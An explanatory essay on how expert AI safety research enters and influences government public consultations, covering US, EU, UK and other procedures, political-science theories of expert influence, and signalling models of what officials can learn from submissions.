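# How much influence expert AI safety research has on policy made through public consultation

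## What a public consultation is and how research enters one

In a public consultation, a government invites anyone to comment on a policy question or draft policy before it decides. Each written response is called a submission, or usually a comment in the United States, where the government's notice and the comments go into a public file called a docket. Governments have long consulted the public on subjects such as air pollution and working conditions. They now also consult on artificial intelligence, which officials often understand less well than the companies and researchers who respond.

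Some of what those people send in is AI safety research, meaning technical and empirical work on how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to measure or prevent it. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether this research affects the decisions that follow. Officials can add a study to the record and thank the researchers for it without changing their decision. Telling whether a study was recorded, acknowledged or acted on takes some knowledge of the procedure.

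### One consultation, from notice to decision

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to collect public comments on open-weight AI models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) follows the process to its end.

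NTIA wrote nine questions, with 52 sub-questions, and published them in February 2024 with background material and definitions. It had received 326 comments by the deadline of 27 March. Individuals sent 241, of which 81 were anonymous. Firms sent 30; think tanks, universities and other research bodies sent 25; nonprofit groups sent 17; and trade associations sent nine. Most people answered only a few of the questions, and some seemed confused by the number of them. NTIA delivered a report to the White House in July 2024.

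NTIA therefore both wrote the questions and assessed the answers, so a researcher's evidence about a risk that no question mentions has no obvious place in the analysis. NTIA's report also only advised on policy and did not decide it. Anyone hoping to change American policy on open weights through this consultation had to influence the report, and the report then had to influence the policy.

### The duty to respond

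Commenters have a stronger position when a US agency proposes a binding rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 then requires notice and comment. The Supreme Court described this procedure in three steps in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015). First, the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule. It then takes written data, views and arguments from anyone interested, and it must "consider and respond to significant comments". Third, it issues the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

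The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, though a complex rule may get 180 or more, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). A White House office reviews significant rules before the draft comes out and again before the final version does.

*What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles comments. A working group drawn from across the agency drafts the rule. This takes two to three years for most major rules. Once the comment period closes, staff or contractors group the form letters, split long comments into pieces and match each piece to the section of the rule it concerns. Contractors may know the rule less well than the working group, and they occasionally misread a comment or file part of it under the wrong section. Specialists then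 answer the pieces assigned to them. The agency's lawyers check the answers and look through the comments for signs that a commenter is preparing to sue.

"Significant comment" has no authoritative definition. The EPA has mostly applied the phrase to comments that stay on topic and bring new data or specific, reasoned arguments. This favors researchers, since a good study offers new data. But comments arrive after two or three years of drafting, when an agency seldom changes its basic approach. Gehrke and Paz find that the changes it does make usually concern technical or legal details.

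Courts enforce an agency's duty to answer comments, as in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), which concerned a federal plan to cut ozone-forming pollution in 23 states. The EPA chose pollution controls by estimating the point at which further spending would do little more to improve the air, and it assumed that all 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that the estimate might change if some states dropped out. The EPA responded with a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states, and it was later unable to apply the plan to 12 of the 23. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers. It thought they were likely to win because the EPA had not given a reasoned answer to the warning.

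The Court did not need to find that the commenters were right about ozone. An agency can meet its duty to respond by properly explaining why it rejects a point, so a careful official reply to a study may only reflect good legal work and is weak evidence that the study persuaded anyone.

Much consultation on AI lacks even this protection because it takes place through requests for information, in which officials invite views without proposing a rule. The NTIA exercise and the consultation for the 2025 US AI Action Plan were both of this kind. In *Perez*, the Court tied the duty to respond to the procedure for binding rules, noted that Congress had exempted general statements of policy, and held that judges may not add procedural requirements of their own. The duty therefore does not apply to requests for information, and officials may summarise the answers, use them or leave them unread.

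The Office of the Federal Register's *New submit a formal comment feature* (2014) points out that a request can still be the first step toward a rule. Facts gathered at that stage can enter the record on which the agency must later base its reasoning. But the agency owes replies to comments on the proposed rule, so a researcher who answered the earlier request and wants a reply would do well to submit the study again.

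The European Union's treaties require the Commission, which drafts legislation, to consult the parties concerned. It posts questionnaires and drafts online, commonly for twelve weeks, and publishes a summary of the responses. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers can rewrite the text long after the consultation has closed, so researchers and lobbyists can try to persuade them too.

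British government departments usually consult by publishing a paper with numbered questions, and later publish a response. No general statute requires them to consult, but when they do, the courts expect them to ask while the proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons and time for an informed answer, and consider the answers conscientiously. Lawyers call these the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case. They require officials to keep an open mind, but not to reply to each serious point.

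### What counts as AI safety research, and its routes in

The definition above covers research of a certain kind, whether a company, a university or a government laboratory did it. It includes experiments on whether a chatbot gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen, studies of how cheaply someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, and methods for detecting that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. It excludes legal analyses of who should pay for damage caused by AI and surveys of public attitudes, however useful these may be to officials. Some cases are borderline. Work on biased medical software, for example, counts if it measures serious harm to patients.

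The simplest way for research to enter a consultation is for the researchers to send their own submission. Their work can also be cited in a comment from a company or campaign group, sometimes without their ever knowing. The disadvantage of this second route is that the commenter chooses what to take from the study. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined such citations in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracting them from comments in 40 US dockets on AI. Both routes leave a public record, at least where the government publishes the comments it receives.

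Researchers also contribute outside the docket by sitting on advisory bodies. The Office of the Federal Register lists the recommendations of federal advisory committees among the things that can prompt an agency to start a rule. After its 2023 consultation on AI, the Australian government set up a temporary expert group, which operated until September 2024, to help design "guardrails" for the technology. Unlike people who only submit written comments, members of such a group can explain a finding, answer objections and return to it at the next meeting.

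Research can also enter a consultation through private meetings. US agencies talk informally with interested people before publishing a draft, and these talks may leave little record. The rules are stricter once the comment period opens. The EPA, for example, must then put at least a summary of any meeting in the docket. In the Australian consultation, 64 people attended three round tables with ministers, but Aaronson and Moreno could not identify them because the government released no details of the participants.

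Testimony is the most public of the spoken routes. Researchers testify at agency hearings and before legislatures. The EPA adds transcripts of its hearings to the docket. Legislatures can question the head of an agency, pass a new law or restrict the agency's funds.

Research may also reach the government before the consultation process starts. An agency's own scientists read journals and preprints (papers made public before peer review), and staff studies are another common reason for beginning a rule. If a finding has already shaped the draft, a comment that repeats it will produce no visible change, so anyone who compares only the draft with the final rule will miss the finding's influence.

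### Neither a vote nor a poll

The Office of the Federal Register says that the comment process is "not like a ballot initiative" and that an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments supported or opposed it. The agency must base its reasoning on the record of comments, scientific data, expert opinion and facts. In law, one sound study can therefore matter more than a mass comment campaign, in which a single group organises many identical or nearly identical letters. In practice, the number of comments can still matter. Gehrke and Paz note that administrators may also weigh a rule's political implications when it attracts substantial public interest.

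The comments also don't show what the public thinks. They come from people who learned of the consultation and cared enough to write, whereas a pollster picks a sample to resemble the population. NTIA received 326 comments, roughly one for every million people in the United States. Its anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, but that is very little evidence of what Americans as a whole think. When Colombia's science ministry consulted on an AI roadmap in early 2024, it left the form open for just over a week and received 73 replies, 42 of them from academia.

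How much say a government is offering is a separate matter. The usual yardstick is a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, known as IAP2, with five levels:

| Level | What the government sets out to do |
| --- | --- |
| Inform | Give the public balanced and objective information about the problem and the options |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions |
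| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that officials understand and consider its concerns |
| Collaborate | Act as a partner of the public in each part of the decision, including the design of the options |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public |

IAP2 places public comment at the second level of its scale. At this level, the government promises to listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the public's input influenced the decision, but it does not promise to act on that input. IAP2's Australasian branch treats every level as legitimate, depending on the project's aims, time and resources.

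Aaronson and Moreno added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". They judged that the United States, Colombia and Australia had all acknowledged the feedback they received but that none had been responsive. Their verdict on Australia looks harsh, since they also report that Australian officials explained how feedback had led to the temporary expert group. The extra levels are still useful, because officials can acknowledge feedback without being responsive to it.

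The scale grades the role a government offers to the public, which does not necessarily match an expert's influence. A researcher might change a rule at the "consult" level by submitting a single comment with the right measurement, or might attend a year of workshops without changing anything.

### Influence, and how to mistake it

A submission is a document in the consultation's file. Acknowledgement is an official mention of a submission or study, whether or not anything changed. For example, in March 2024, six days before NTIA's deadline for comments, the head of the agency said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation. This was acknowledgement, although he did not say what the concerns were and some comments had presumably not yet arrived.

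Research has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. The difference may be small, such as a changed threshold or a delay of six months. It may also be invisible, because if a study persuades officials to keep a clause they were about to drop, the clause will be the same in the draft and the final rule. A study can also have influence even if its submission to the consultation had none, for example if the agency's staff had read it two years earlier.

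Nobody can observe what a rule would have been without a group's input, so people credit the group with whatever parts of the rule match its requests. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has criticized this inference in research on regulatory capture, the control of a regulator by the interests it is supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2013) write in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of scholars found correlations between agencies' decisions and the wishes of industry, but few could show that capture explained them. The regulator might have been representing a legitimate interest, it might have had sound reasons to give weight to some feature of the firms, or the public and the industry might have wanted the same thing on that occasion.

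In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed the established stations, which stood to gain from keeping rivals out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that the evidence for this explanation is "essentially zero". Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

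Tran and colleagues apply the same caution to AI rules, where it is as relevant to safety researchers as to companies. Suppose researchers ask for independent testing of powerful models and the final rule requires it. The minister may have promised it in an election campaign, or the largest developers may also have asked for it. To claim influence, the researchers would need some sign that the rule was going to be different, such as an earlier draft without the requirement, and some evidence that their work caused the change.

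An invented example shows how much the three things can differ. A government drafts a rule requiring developers to test in English, before releasing a model, whether its safeguards resist misuse. A university group submits a study in which the same safeguards fail far more often in Bengali and Swahili. The official summary describes the study accurately and thanks the group for "valuable evidence". But the government had chosen English because of cost before it opened the consultation, and it never reconsidered, so the final rule repeats the draft's testing requirement word for word.

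## Theories of what experts do when the public is consulted

Political scientists and sociologists have argued for about half a century over how often officials praise a study and then ignore it, and over what else experts can achieve. The main theories came from work on social programmes, the ozone layer, water and immigration, not AI or online consultations, so applying them to public consultations on AI takes some guesswork.

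A second invented case makes the theories easier to compare. A government asks whether developers should have to let outsiders test powerful models before release. A researcher submits the results of a trial in which 60 people with no laboratory training each wrote a plan for growing a dangerous virus. Half could use a chatbot, and the rest had only a search engine. The chatbot group got twice as many steps right.

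### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke sorts experts into four types by how they deal with decision-makers, a scheme he summarises in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. A pure scientist does not want to engage with policy, and Pielke doubts that many exist, since funders nearly always expect research to be useful. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions but does not recommend a policy. An issue advocate narrows the range of options by arguing for one. An honest broker widens or clarifies the range and leaves the choice to others, much as a travel website lists flights without picking a destination.

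A pure scientist would publish the virus trial and ignore the consultation. An arbiter would wait for officials to ask whether chatbots help novices, then answer that this one did, on paper. An advocate would cite the trial in a demand for compulsory testing. A broker would list options for the government, such as compulsory testing, limiting the model to vetted users or tightening checks on buyers of synthetic DNA, and say what the trial implies about each.

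Pielke derives the four roles by combining the positions in two disagreements. One is about democracy, where, according to the magazine American Scientist, he contrasts James Madison's view, in which scientists join the contest of interests like anyone else, with the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's, in which experts clarify the options for whoever has to choose. The other is about whether research simply supplies facts for policy or whether researchers and the users of research shape each other's work.

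| | Research supplies the facts and policy follows | Researchers and users shape each other's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy as competing interests | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Democracy as a choice among options that experts clarify | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The right role for an expert depends on how far people share values and how uncertain the facts are. When a tornado approaches, everyone in the building wants to survive, and a forecast of its path almost settles what to do. No measurement would settle national policy on abortion, where people's values conflict. In the book, Pielke reserves the roles of pure scientist and arbiter for cases like the tornado, where people agree on values and uncertainty is low. The virus trial falls between the two. Hardly anyone wants to help novices grow viruses, but people disagree about what they would give up to prevent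 it, and a written plan leaves doubt about what would happen in a laboratory. An arbiter could report the trial's result, but choosing a policy would require advocates or brokers.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as a finding. Our researcher would become one if she claimed that her trial proves the government must require testing, because the trial measured only what people wrote in a plan.

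The main challenge to the honest broker predates Pielke's book and comes from Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, who argued that no expert has the time, information or value-free perspective to identify the correct policy. He wanted analysts to stop claiming to serve the public interest and to be thoughtful partisans instead. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), revives his argument. The objection is strongest if the broker must have no stake in the outcome, which is how Adler (2007) reads Pielke in *Devaluing Science*. Somebody has to decide which options to present, and that choice is partly political.

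Pielke concedes much of this. He says that individuals have biases and rarely know everything relevant, so committees with good links to policymakers should do most of the arbitrating and brokering. He also thinks brokers are unnecessary when advocates together cover the available choices. A consultation with submissions from every side might therefore make a broker unnecessary even if every commenter is an advocate, though it would still miss any option that no group had a reason to propose.

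Pielke advises experts on how to act more than he explains their influence, so his account yields few firm predictions. It does suggest that advocates will outnumber brokers among submissions, and that a finding will settle a decision only where people already want the same thing. Tran and colleagues have applied his typology to comments on AI, treating a commenter's choice of sources as a way to broaden or narrow the options. But even a perfect broker may go unheard, because there are now many more voices. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a small group of scientific advisers once had real influence in Washington, but that individual scientists now get lost in the crowd.

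### Weiss on slow influence

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, studied what happens to research after officials receive it. She thought officials rarely read a report and use it to make a decision, though people tend to assume they do. Carrie Conaway, who has worked on connecting research with policy, singles out a line from Weiss's 1977 article "Research for Policy's Sake" saying that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems".

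Weiss argued that research rarely affects decisions directly because many conditions must be met, according to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The issue must depend partly on information, and people must know what information they need. The research must fit the available choices, give clear and well-supported results, and arrive before officials decide. Officials must also understand it, and it can't conflict with strong political interests. Weiss found that the occasional studies with a direct effect usually changed narrow, low-level decisions.

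AI consultations can easily fail to meet several of these conditions. NTIA's officials, for instance, had no power to decide American policy on open-weight models. Our researcher may submit her trial results after ministers have decided, or after the developer has replaced the chatbot she tested.

Weiss expected research to work mostly through what she called enlightenment, in which concepts and general findings spread among informed people until they change how officials see a problem. The virus trial, for example, compared a chatbot with a search engine to measure marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technologies already allow. Officials might remember this design even if they forget the trial. If trials like this lead them to ask about marginal risk in every later consultation, the researcher has influenced policy, possibly without being cited.

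*The political use of knowledge in the policy process* (Daviter, 2015) quotes Weiss's estimate that decision-makers may need five to ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence. Developers will have replaced any particular chatbot well before then, so if Weiss is right, AI safety researchers should have more lasting influence through their concepts and methods than through their results.

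Influence this slow is hard to distinguish from no influence. Daviter complains that scholars have left the mechanism largely unexplained. He notes that Weiss, who called the process "knowledge creep", described the term as a largely descriptive metaphor. She also did not think the process necessarily favored true ideas. Mistaken or sensational ideas can spread in the same way, and advocates of almost any policy can find some research to support it.

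A defender of Weiss could reply that ideas can be traced by finding out when a term entered official documents, who introduced it and how officials had described the problem before. Enlightenment is a testable claim when such evidence exists, but without it, crediting a policy to a study from ten years earlier is little better than guessing.

### Haas on experts who agree

Peter Haas, an American political scientist, thought experts could have a much more direct effect if they agreed with each other. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) calls such a group an epistemic community. He defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

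By Haas's definition, most participants in a consultation don't belong to an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share values and goals but may not agree on causes, while members of a profession share methods but may want quite different policies. Haas also suggests that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on.

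Experts of this kind gain power when officials do not understand a problem well enough to know what they want. Officials often notice this only after a crisis. Politicians can usually tell who their allies are and which policies will help them stay in office, but a shock may leave them unsure of both. They then turn to people who can explain the causes, the likely effects of each option and who would win or lose. The experts can rule out options as unworkable and even change a government's view of its own interests. If they also get posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis.

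If Haas is right, the virus trial would have little influence as a lone submission, but more if the researcher belonged to a network whose members accepted this kind of trial as good evidence, wanted the same rule and had colleagues inside the ministry. The network's best opportunity might come after someone had tried to misuse a chatbot in this way, when officials would ask its members for advice without waiting for a consultation.

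Haas writes that politics tends to decide an issue when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions. Earlier studies of American regulation had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. Haas concludes from this study that experts could agree only in areas removed from the political fight.

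This is a problem for AI safety researchers, who disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Tran and colleagues point out that AI also lacks a single body that could form an expert consensus. Researchers would therefore probably have influence on narrower points where they do agree, perhaps on how easily someone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model.

Haas argues that even experts whom politicians choose for political reasons sometimes impose their own views. He accepts that politicians often want advice to justify a policy they already favour, or to have someone to blame if it fails. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept to their scientific beliefs against its immediate economic interests.

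Successful cases alone can't show how often experts succeed. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had focused on groups of scientists and single cases. Haas, however, had wanted scholars to compare countries and organisations where an expert community was active with others where it was not, and to look at policy before, during and after its activity. For AI, that would mean comparing governments that faced similar risks but had very different contact with safety researchers.

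### Sabatier on experts in rival camps

Paul Sabatier was interested in disputes that go on for decades, with experts on each side. He and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. He and Christopher Weible revised it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007).

An advocacy coalition consists of people who hold similar beliefs about a policy field and coordinate their efforts to some degree. It can include legislators, officials, lobbyists, journalists, judges and researchers. A field usually has two to five of these coalitions, and their members' beliefs have three layers:

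- Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality. People mostly acquire them in childhood.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field, for instance how serious its main problem is and how far government should intervene.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a program's budget or the causes of a problem in one place.

New evidence can change secondary beliefs but seldom changes the two deeper layers. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, one camp wanted to develop land and the other wanted to preserve it. Both camps could still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

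Sabatier and Weible base their theory on social psychology. People filter new information through what they already believe, and they feel losses more strongly than gains. They therefore come to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are, which Sabatier and Weible call the "devil shift". Information is one of six resources that coalitions use against their opponents, along with legal authority, public support, activists, money and skilled leaders. Coalitions use information to hold members together, rebut opponents and persuade officials, and they sometimes distort it.

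A group that wants strict controls would cite the doubled score in the virus trial. A group that favours open release would answer that nobody in the trial did any laboratory work and that 60 people is a small sample. Neither would change its mind about whether the state should control powerful models. But if the government had already decided on compulsory testing, the trial might lead it to require tests with novices as well as specialists.

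The two authors expect major policy change to come mainly from a shock, such as a disaster or a change of government, or from a stalemate so painful that every side prefers to negotiate. They also describe a forum in which opponents can learn from each other. It includes every relevant group, has a neutral chair, is funded by more than one camp and meets perhaps six times over a year or so. Its members debate questions that research can at least partly answer. Written consultations have very few of these features. Commenters usually write once and separately, to an agency that may itself belong to one of the camps.

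Edella Schlager, a political scientist, objected that people who share beliefs do not necessarily work together, since each could leave the effort to others. In reply, Sabatier and Weible cite a study of protected marine areas in California. Weible had asked participants which organisations they tried to coordinate with, and the resulting groups matched their policy core beliefs. This shows that such coalitions can exist but doesn't explain why members contribute, and Sabatier and Weible admit that no study had yet tested their explanations.

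Daviter criticises Sabatier on different grounds, for concentrating on technical knowledge and leaving little room for evidence to change how people understand a problem. This criticism may apply especially to AI policy, which is fairly new. Sabatier and Weible distinguish new policy fields from mature ones, where specialists have opposed each other for years. Some officials working on AI may not have joined a camp yet, so a well-timed study could affect which beliefs they form. If Sabatier is right about mature fields, studies should have less of this influence as the camps become more fixed.

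### Boswell on symbolic uses

Christina Boswell, who studies European immigration policy, argues that officials often want research for reasons other than learning whether its findings are true. *The political functions of expert knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes three uses. Officials use research instrumentally when it helps them choose or adjust a policy. They use it to legitimise their organisation when being seen to consult experts strengthens its claim to money or to control over a subject. They use it to substantiate a position when it lends authority to something they already want.

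A new AI office that received the virus trial might include it in a long published list of studies it had considered, to show that it is competent. The list would serve that purpose whatever the trial had found. A minister who had already promised compulsory testing might quote the trial because it supported her promise, and would have quoted something else if the trial had found no effect.

*The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2009) argues that policymakers are just as likely to value research for these symbolic reasons as for improving policy. The book begins with the fashion for "evidence-based" policy, which the British Labour government elected in 1997 took up enthusiastically. A government that has promised to follow the evidence needs research it can cite to show that it is doing so.

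Boswell argues that the main use an organisation makes of research depends partly on how stable the organisation seems, where its legitimacy comes from, how contested the subject is and how people settle disputes about it. An insecure new agency has more reason to display its expertise than an old one that the public judges by results. In a bitter dispute, officials have more reason to look for studies that support their side.

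It is hard to prove that a particular decision involved symbolic use, in which officials cite research to justify a choice they have already made. Officials do not say when they are doing this, and the same study may both persuade a minister and help her defend the policy. Symbolic use is the better explanation if officials committed to a policy before reading the submissions and then cited only those that supported it, but not if they discussed unfavourable studies and changed the draft.

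Symbolic use can also have unplanned consequences. An agency that has built its reputation on expert advice may find it awkward to overrule its experts later. Daviter thinks scholars have paid too much attention to research used to justify decisions already made, and too little to its use in struggles over who gets to decide. A security ministry could cite the virus trial to argue that chatbots are a weapons problem and belong under its control, while an industry ministry insisted that they are ordinary products. If the security ministry won, policy might change quickly and substantially. Daviter calls this a knowledge shift, in contrast to Weiss's slow creep. One sign of it would be a different department running the next consultation.

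### Who should count as an expert

Sheila Jasanoff examined how American regulators decide who the experts are in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration. Regulators often need an answer before science has settled the question, so advisers negotiate as well as reporting facts. They negotiate with officials, and with each other, over what counts as adequate evidence and where science ends and policy begins. Jasanoff thought this could make advice more widely acceptable, and she did not regard it as corrupting the science.

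A committee reviewing the virus trial would have to decide how well a good written plan predicts success in a laboratory, and virology can answer only part of that question. A member who mainly fears a pandemic might accept weaker evidence of danger than one who mainly fears holding back useful medicine. If Jasanoff is right, the committee's minutes should show members arguing about standards of proof, even if its final report presents their conclusion as purely scientific.

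Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, worried that arguments like these left no reason to listen to experts in particular. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they agreed that certified scientists should not decide everything alone, but complained that supporters of wider participation had not said where it should stop. They wanted technical judgement to rest with people who have relevant expertise, with or without a degree. They distinguished "contributory" expertise, enough to do the work of a field, from "interactional" expertise, enough to discuss that work competently with people who do it.

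Collins and Evans's best example came from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain had left radioactive caesium on the hills there after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks because they relied on knowledge of clay soils, but the hills have acid, peaty soils and the contamination lasted for years. When scientists fenced in some sheep for an experiment, farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, and they were right. Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers were experts whom the officials had failed to recognise, so the case did not support asking the general public about caesium.

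On this view, officials assessing the virus trial should listen to virologists, people who design tests of AI systems, and laboratory technicians who know which steps go wrong in practice. A thousand letters from people with no such experience should carry no weight in judging whether the chatbot helps novices.

Wynne thought Collins and Evans had missed much of what his own research had shown. In *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003), he argued that they took the question itself as given, when scientists and officials had decided what the problem was before asking who was qualified to solve it. Members of the public often dispute that definition of the problem. They may ask who benefits from a technology, who will be responsible if it fails and whether anyone needs it. These concerns are separate from the technical question, and knowing virology gives nobody a special right to dismiss them.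 Jasanoff, replying to Collins and Evans in the same year, argued that institutions help to decide who counts as an expert, and that the public needs ways to hold those experts to account.

In the virus case, the government asked whether outsiders should test models before release. Someone might write in to ask why a company is allowed to release such a model at all, or why the public should bear the risk while the company keeps the profit. The trial is irrelevant to these questions, and a virologist has no more authority to answer them than anyone else.

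Collins and Evans replied that they had never meant to keep citizens out of politics. In later work they separated a technical phase, where expertise should count, from a political phase, where everyone has a say and citizens may overrule the technical advice. This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because both sides can accept that a vote will not show how well novices performed, and that scientists have no special authority over how much risk a country should run. But the phases overlap. Choosing a search engine as the comparison, for example, is a technical decision, but whoever makes it assumes that people should accept whatever risk the internet already poses.

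Consultations make this overlap worse because officials write the questions first. The EPA's usual test for a significant comment, for example, suits the technical phase, but it also makes it easy for officials to dismiss people who think the question is wrong as off-topic. If Wynne is right, we would expect many comments from individuals to challenge the question, and official summaries to classify those comments as off-topic or omit them.

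### What each account predicts

Several of these accounts could be true at once. One side might cite a trial to support its position this year, and the same trial might change how people frame the debate ten years later. An official summary that only mentioned the virus trial would be consistent with nearly all of the accounts, so the table focuses on findings that would help tell them apart. It omits Collins and Evans because they mainly argue about how people ought to decide.

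| Account | What one should find if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four roles | Evidence settles decisions where people share goals and the facts are fairly certain; elsewhere it only informs the choice | Single studies regularly settle disputes about values |
| Enlightenment | Researchers' concepts enter official questions and drafts years later, often without citation | Officials' ways of describing the problem stay the same, or change before the research appears |
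| Epistemic communities | Experts who agree gain influence after a shock, especially if they hold posts in government | Governments with and without such experts adopt the same policies, or divided experts do just as well |
| Advocacy coalitions | Rival camps use the same study differently; evidence changes technical details but not main positions | Leading opponents change their main positions because of a study, without a shock or a negotiation |
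| Symbolic use | Officials commit themselves first and then cite helpful studies, or publicise research that their drafters never use | Officials seek out unwelcome findings and change drafts because of them |
| Negotiated advice | Records of expert committees show bargaining over standards of proof and the limits of science | Advisers with different policy views apply the same standards without dispute |
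| Public framing | Many commenters reject the official question, and summaries leave their objection out | Commenters mostly accept the question, or officials rewrite it when they don't |

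## Models of what an official can learn from submissions

Unlike Boswell's minister, who had made up her mind before she read any submissions, an official with an open mind must decide how far to believe people who want something from him. Economists and political scientists study this problem with signalling models. In these models, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both of them.

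Schnakenberg and Turner's *Formal Theories of Special Interest Influence* describes a resurgence of formal models of how money affects politics. Some treat lobbying as a trade of money for favours, and others as free help for politicians who already agree with the lobbyist. Models in which lobbyists supply information fit public consultations best, since most commenters can offer an official little besides what they know.

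### One warning

Suppose an official puts the probability that a new AI system is dangerous at 0.3 and will restrict the system if that probability rises above 0.5. A researcher tests the system and submits the result. Her test is right 80% of the time, whether a system is dangerous or safe.

Among 1,000 systems like this one, each with one sender, about 300 are dangerous. The test flags 240 of those and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 safe ones, so 240 of the 380 warnings are correct. An honest warning should raise the official's estimate of the probability of danger to about 0.63, and he restricts the system. An honest all-clear should lower his estimate to about 0.10.

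Now suppose half of all senders would warn whatever they found, and the official can't tell which ones they are. The honest half send 190 warnings, of which 120 are correct. The other half send 500, of which 150 are correct only because that many of the systems happen to be dangerous. In total, 270 of the 690 warnings are correct, so a single warning raises the official's belief that a system is dangerous to only about 0.39. He does nothing, even if the warning came from an honest researcher.

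In this example, one warning is enough only if fewer than one sender in five would warn regardless of the test result. An opponent of the restriction can therefore cast doubt on the sender without disputing the test. *Merchants of doubt*, by Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, models companies that do this by suggesting that a campaign group may be radical and have no credibility, or by setting up a think tank to oppose it.

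In this example, only honest senders report that a system passed, so an official can give such a report full weight. A group known for raising alarms is therefore most persuasive when it reports a pass.

If every sender would warn regardless, a warning carries no information and the official's belief stays at 0.3. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves more generally that a receiver will ignore a message if he understands that the sender always wants the same action and can say anything without penalty. Little also shows that messages cannot raise or lower a rational receiver's belief on average. If the official expected the submissions to leave him more worried on average, he should already be more worried. In the honest case, 38% of messages raise his belief to 0.63 and 62% lower it to 0.10, which averages to the initial 0.3.

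### Why listen to someone with an agenda?

People do persuade each other, so at least one assumption behind that result must usually be false. For example, the two sides may partly want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's can still be informative, but only by reporting which range the truth falls in.

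In a simple model, an official sets a rule whose right level of strictness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the researcher knows the right level, and she wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than that. The official can't take an exact figure from her literally, because she would add 0.1 to it. But she can credibly tell him whether the right level is above or below 0.3, and he then picks the middle of that range, 0.65 or 0.15. If the right level is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both of his choices, so she never gains by naming the wrong range. If she wanted only 0.05 extra, she could credibly distinguish three ranges. If she wanted 0.25 extra or more, she could not credibly tell him anything. A submission that only calls a risk "high" may therefore be as precise as its sender can credibly be.

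*Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) found that when a group's interests partly conflict with a policymaker's, lobbying can inform the policymaker only if sending messages costs the group something. In the model, the policymaker responds to the kind of group that sent the message rather than to the content as such. The cost requirement is a problem for consultations, where anyone can send a comment for almost nothing.

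Research does take effort, though, and Little explains that for this to make a message believable, the effort must be a greater burden on senders whose news is bad for their case. Suppose a researcher already suspects the truth and repeats her test until it gives a warning. She needs 1.25 runs on average if the system is dangerous, but five if it is safe. If the restriction is worth the effort of three runs to her, she will run the test only when the system is dangerous, so her warning is believable. If it is worth a hundred runs, or if runs become very easy, she will repeat the test until she gets a warning whether the system is dangerous or safe. The official should then ask how many times she ran the test.

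An official can also check some submissions. In another of the models Little reviews, senders can keep quiet but can't lie, because the receiver can verify what they report. The receiver therefore suspects that a silent sender is hiding something unfavourable. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and only developers with above-average scores publish them. An official will assume that a silent developer scores about 0.25, so a developer with 0.4 would do better to publish, and by the same reasoning nearly every developer ends up publishing. The official can draw this inference only if he knows that the developer has a score to hide, and he often won't, because companies need not announce every test they run.

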